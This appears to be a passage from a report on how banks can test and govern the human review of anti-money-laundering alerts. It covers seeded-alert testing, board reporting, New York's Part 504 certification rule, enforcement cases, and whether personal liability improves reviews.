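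A firm could set a limit on analysts' workloads by testing different workloads and finding the point at which analysts begin to miss more seeded alerts. Reliably detecting even a serious decline takes a large test. The firm needs about 200 seeded alerts at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%.

These proposals for overloaded reviewers are plausible but largely untested. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias (people's tendency to trust automated results too much) and decision fatigue as well-studied problems. However, they give no test results for the remedies, and they don't say how many failures to seed or what the maximum load should be.

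In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a count of completed reviews is not evidence that oversight works. They also say an overseer needs the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, and the authority and means to intervene.

An auditor can use this list to work out why someone missed a seeded alert. If the decisive fact was not on the screen, the firm should change the display. If the analyst saw it and misunderstood it, the firm should change the training. If the analyst understood it but could not stop the activity, neither change would help.

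Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This exercise tested whether people can use the template and whether it exposes weak designs. They did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards, and they say how to evaluate oversight is still an open question.

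### What the board should receive

Boards can ask for test results as well as activity figures. In January 2025, Patriot Bank in Connecticut signed an agreement with the OCC that partly covers its prepaid card business. Law360 (2025) reports that management must give the board detailed figures on this business, including alert closures. The bank must also ensure that staff review all suspicious activity and fraud alerts, and search past activity for anything it should have reported. That search tests earlier reviews better than closure figures do, because it can find cases that staff wrongly closed.

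The board should see the results of a random sample of closed alerts, the catch rate on seeded alerts, and the unfinished serious cases. If a report shows only that the team closed 20,000 alerts and has none overdue, the board would reasonably conclude that the team is keeping up. If it also shows that nine of 300 randomly sampled closures were wrong, the board learns that about 600 of the 20,000 were probably wrong, with a plausible range of 280 to 1,120.

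A bank can have a quality check in place but rarely carry it out. The OCC (2023) summarizes an appeal by a bank that had promised to regularly review how it tracked suspicious activity. By the time of the examination, the bank had produced only one quality control report, which did not cover all the logs in question. In another summary, apparently of the same dispute, the OCC (2023) reports that the bank argued it had put the process in place on time. A board should therefore ask to see the reports and ask what changed because of them, not just whether a process exists.

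Good tests do little if nobody acts on the results. NYDFS's *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (2023) records that internal assessments and outside reviews had flagged some of the company's failings since at least 2018. The person who runs the tests should also report directly to the board, so that executives can't remove bad news before the board sees it, as they did at US Bank.

### New York's annual certification

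New York requires a firm's board or senior officers to certify that its transaction monitoring complies with state rules. NYDFS adopted the requirement, Part 504, after an investigation found shortcomings that it blamed partly on weak governance and oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Requires Board or Senior Officers to Certify AML and Sanctions Compliance*. The rule, as published by Justia, requires written protocols for how staff investigate alerts, who decides whether to file a report, and how they document the decision. Firms must also give the programme enough funding and qualified staff to comply.

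*Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, sets an April 15 deadline each year for the certification and requires firms to keep the supporting records for five years. According to Crisil, an analytics company, the signatories state that they have reviewed the necessary documents, that they have taken all steps necessary to confirm compliance, and that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies.

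The original proposal was stricter in two ways. It would have required the chief compliance officer to certify, but JD Supra reports that the final rule requires certification by the board or by senior managers, who may work in compliance. The proposal would also have banned firms from changing their monitoring to reduce SARs because of alert volumes or limited resources. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) points out that this would have stopped firms from adjusting systems that produced too many false positives. The final rule gives firms some flexibility to make such adjustments.

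Part 504 does not explicitly require an error rate for closed alerts or a test of reviewers' decisions. A firm could therefore have complete documentation even if its reviews are poor. But a director who must take "all steps necessary" has good reason to ask for both the error rate and the test results before signing.

New York penalized Robinhood Crypto for filing an improper certification for 2019. LexBlog reports that the certification was improper because the firm's monitoring did not meet all the requirements. According to Steptoe's *DFS's First Enforcement Action Against a Blockchain Company*, the firm lacked adequate staff in 2019 and 2020, while alerts across the whole Robinhood group rose by more than 500%. Orrick's *NYDFS Fines Trading Platform for BSA/AML, Transaction Monitoring and Cybersecurity Lapses* (2022) reports that the firm paid $30 million for these and other failures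 and had to hire an independent consultant. New York imposed the penalty on the company more than two years after the end of 2019.

### Whether personal liability improves review

The US Treasury went further in March 2020, when FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, US Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* describes this as the first such penalty and puts the bank's penalties at $613 million. ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reports that some people doubted the fine was legal because they believed only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are accountable for gaps in a programme.

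The case for personal liability is that shareholders pay most of a company's fine, while the executive who kept the budget low may already have collected a bonus or left. A personal penalty gives that executive a reason to hire analysts or disclose a shortage of them. It is most likely to improve reviews when it applies to people who control staffing and thresholds and who knew about the problem.

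Holding analysts liable for individual mistakes could discourage them from reviewing alerts. Suppose an unnecessary SAR costs $500 in staff time, and an analyst expects to lose $5,000 for missing a real case. If the analyst gives both costs equal weight, filing makes sense when the chance of a real case is above 10%. If personal liability raises the expected loss to $50,000, the threshold falls to 1%. At the example bank, 3.85% of alerts are true, so the analyst would have a reason to report a typical alert without examining it. The firm would then have no backlog and file plenty of reports without reviewing its alerts.

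Blaming reviewers can also protect the people who made good reviews impossible. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organizations, especially when they are held responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent. An analyst with 11 seconds for each alert is in that position. New York's decision not to require the chief compliance officer to sign reduces this risk, because directors have more control over the budget.

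Personal liability may also discourage testing. A director who commissions a second review and learns that 600 alerts were wrongly closed cannot honestly sign an unqualified certification, while one who never commissions a review may feel safer. Regulators can reduce this incentive by treating failure to test as a fault in itself, and by being more lenient with people who find a problem, disclose it and pay to fix it.

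One penalty and one certification rule can't show which of these effects is larger. A useful study would compare firms covered by Part 504 with similar firms elsewhere, before and after the rule took effect. It would need to count the SARs investigators found useful and the true cases the firms missed, because a rise in filings could come from either better reviews or more defensive reporting.
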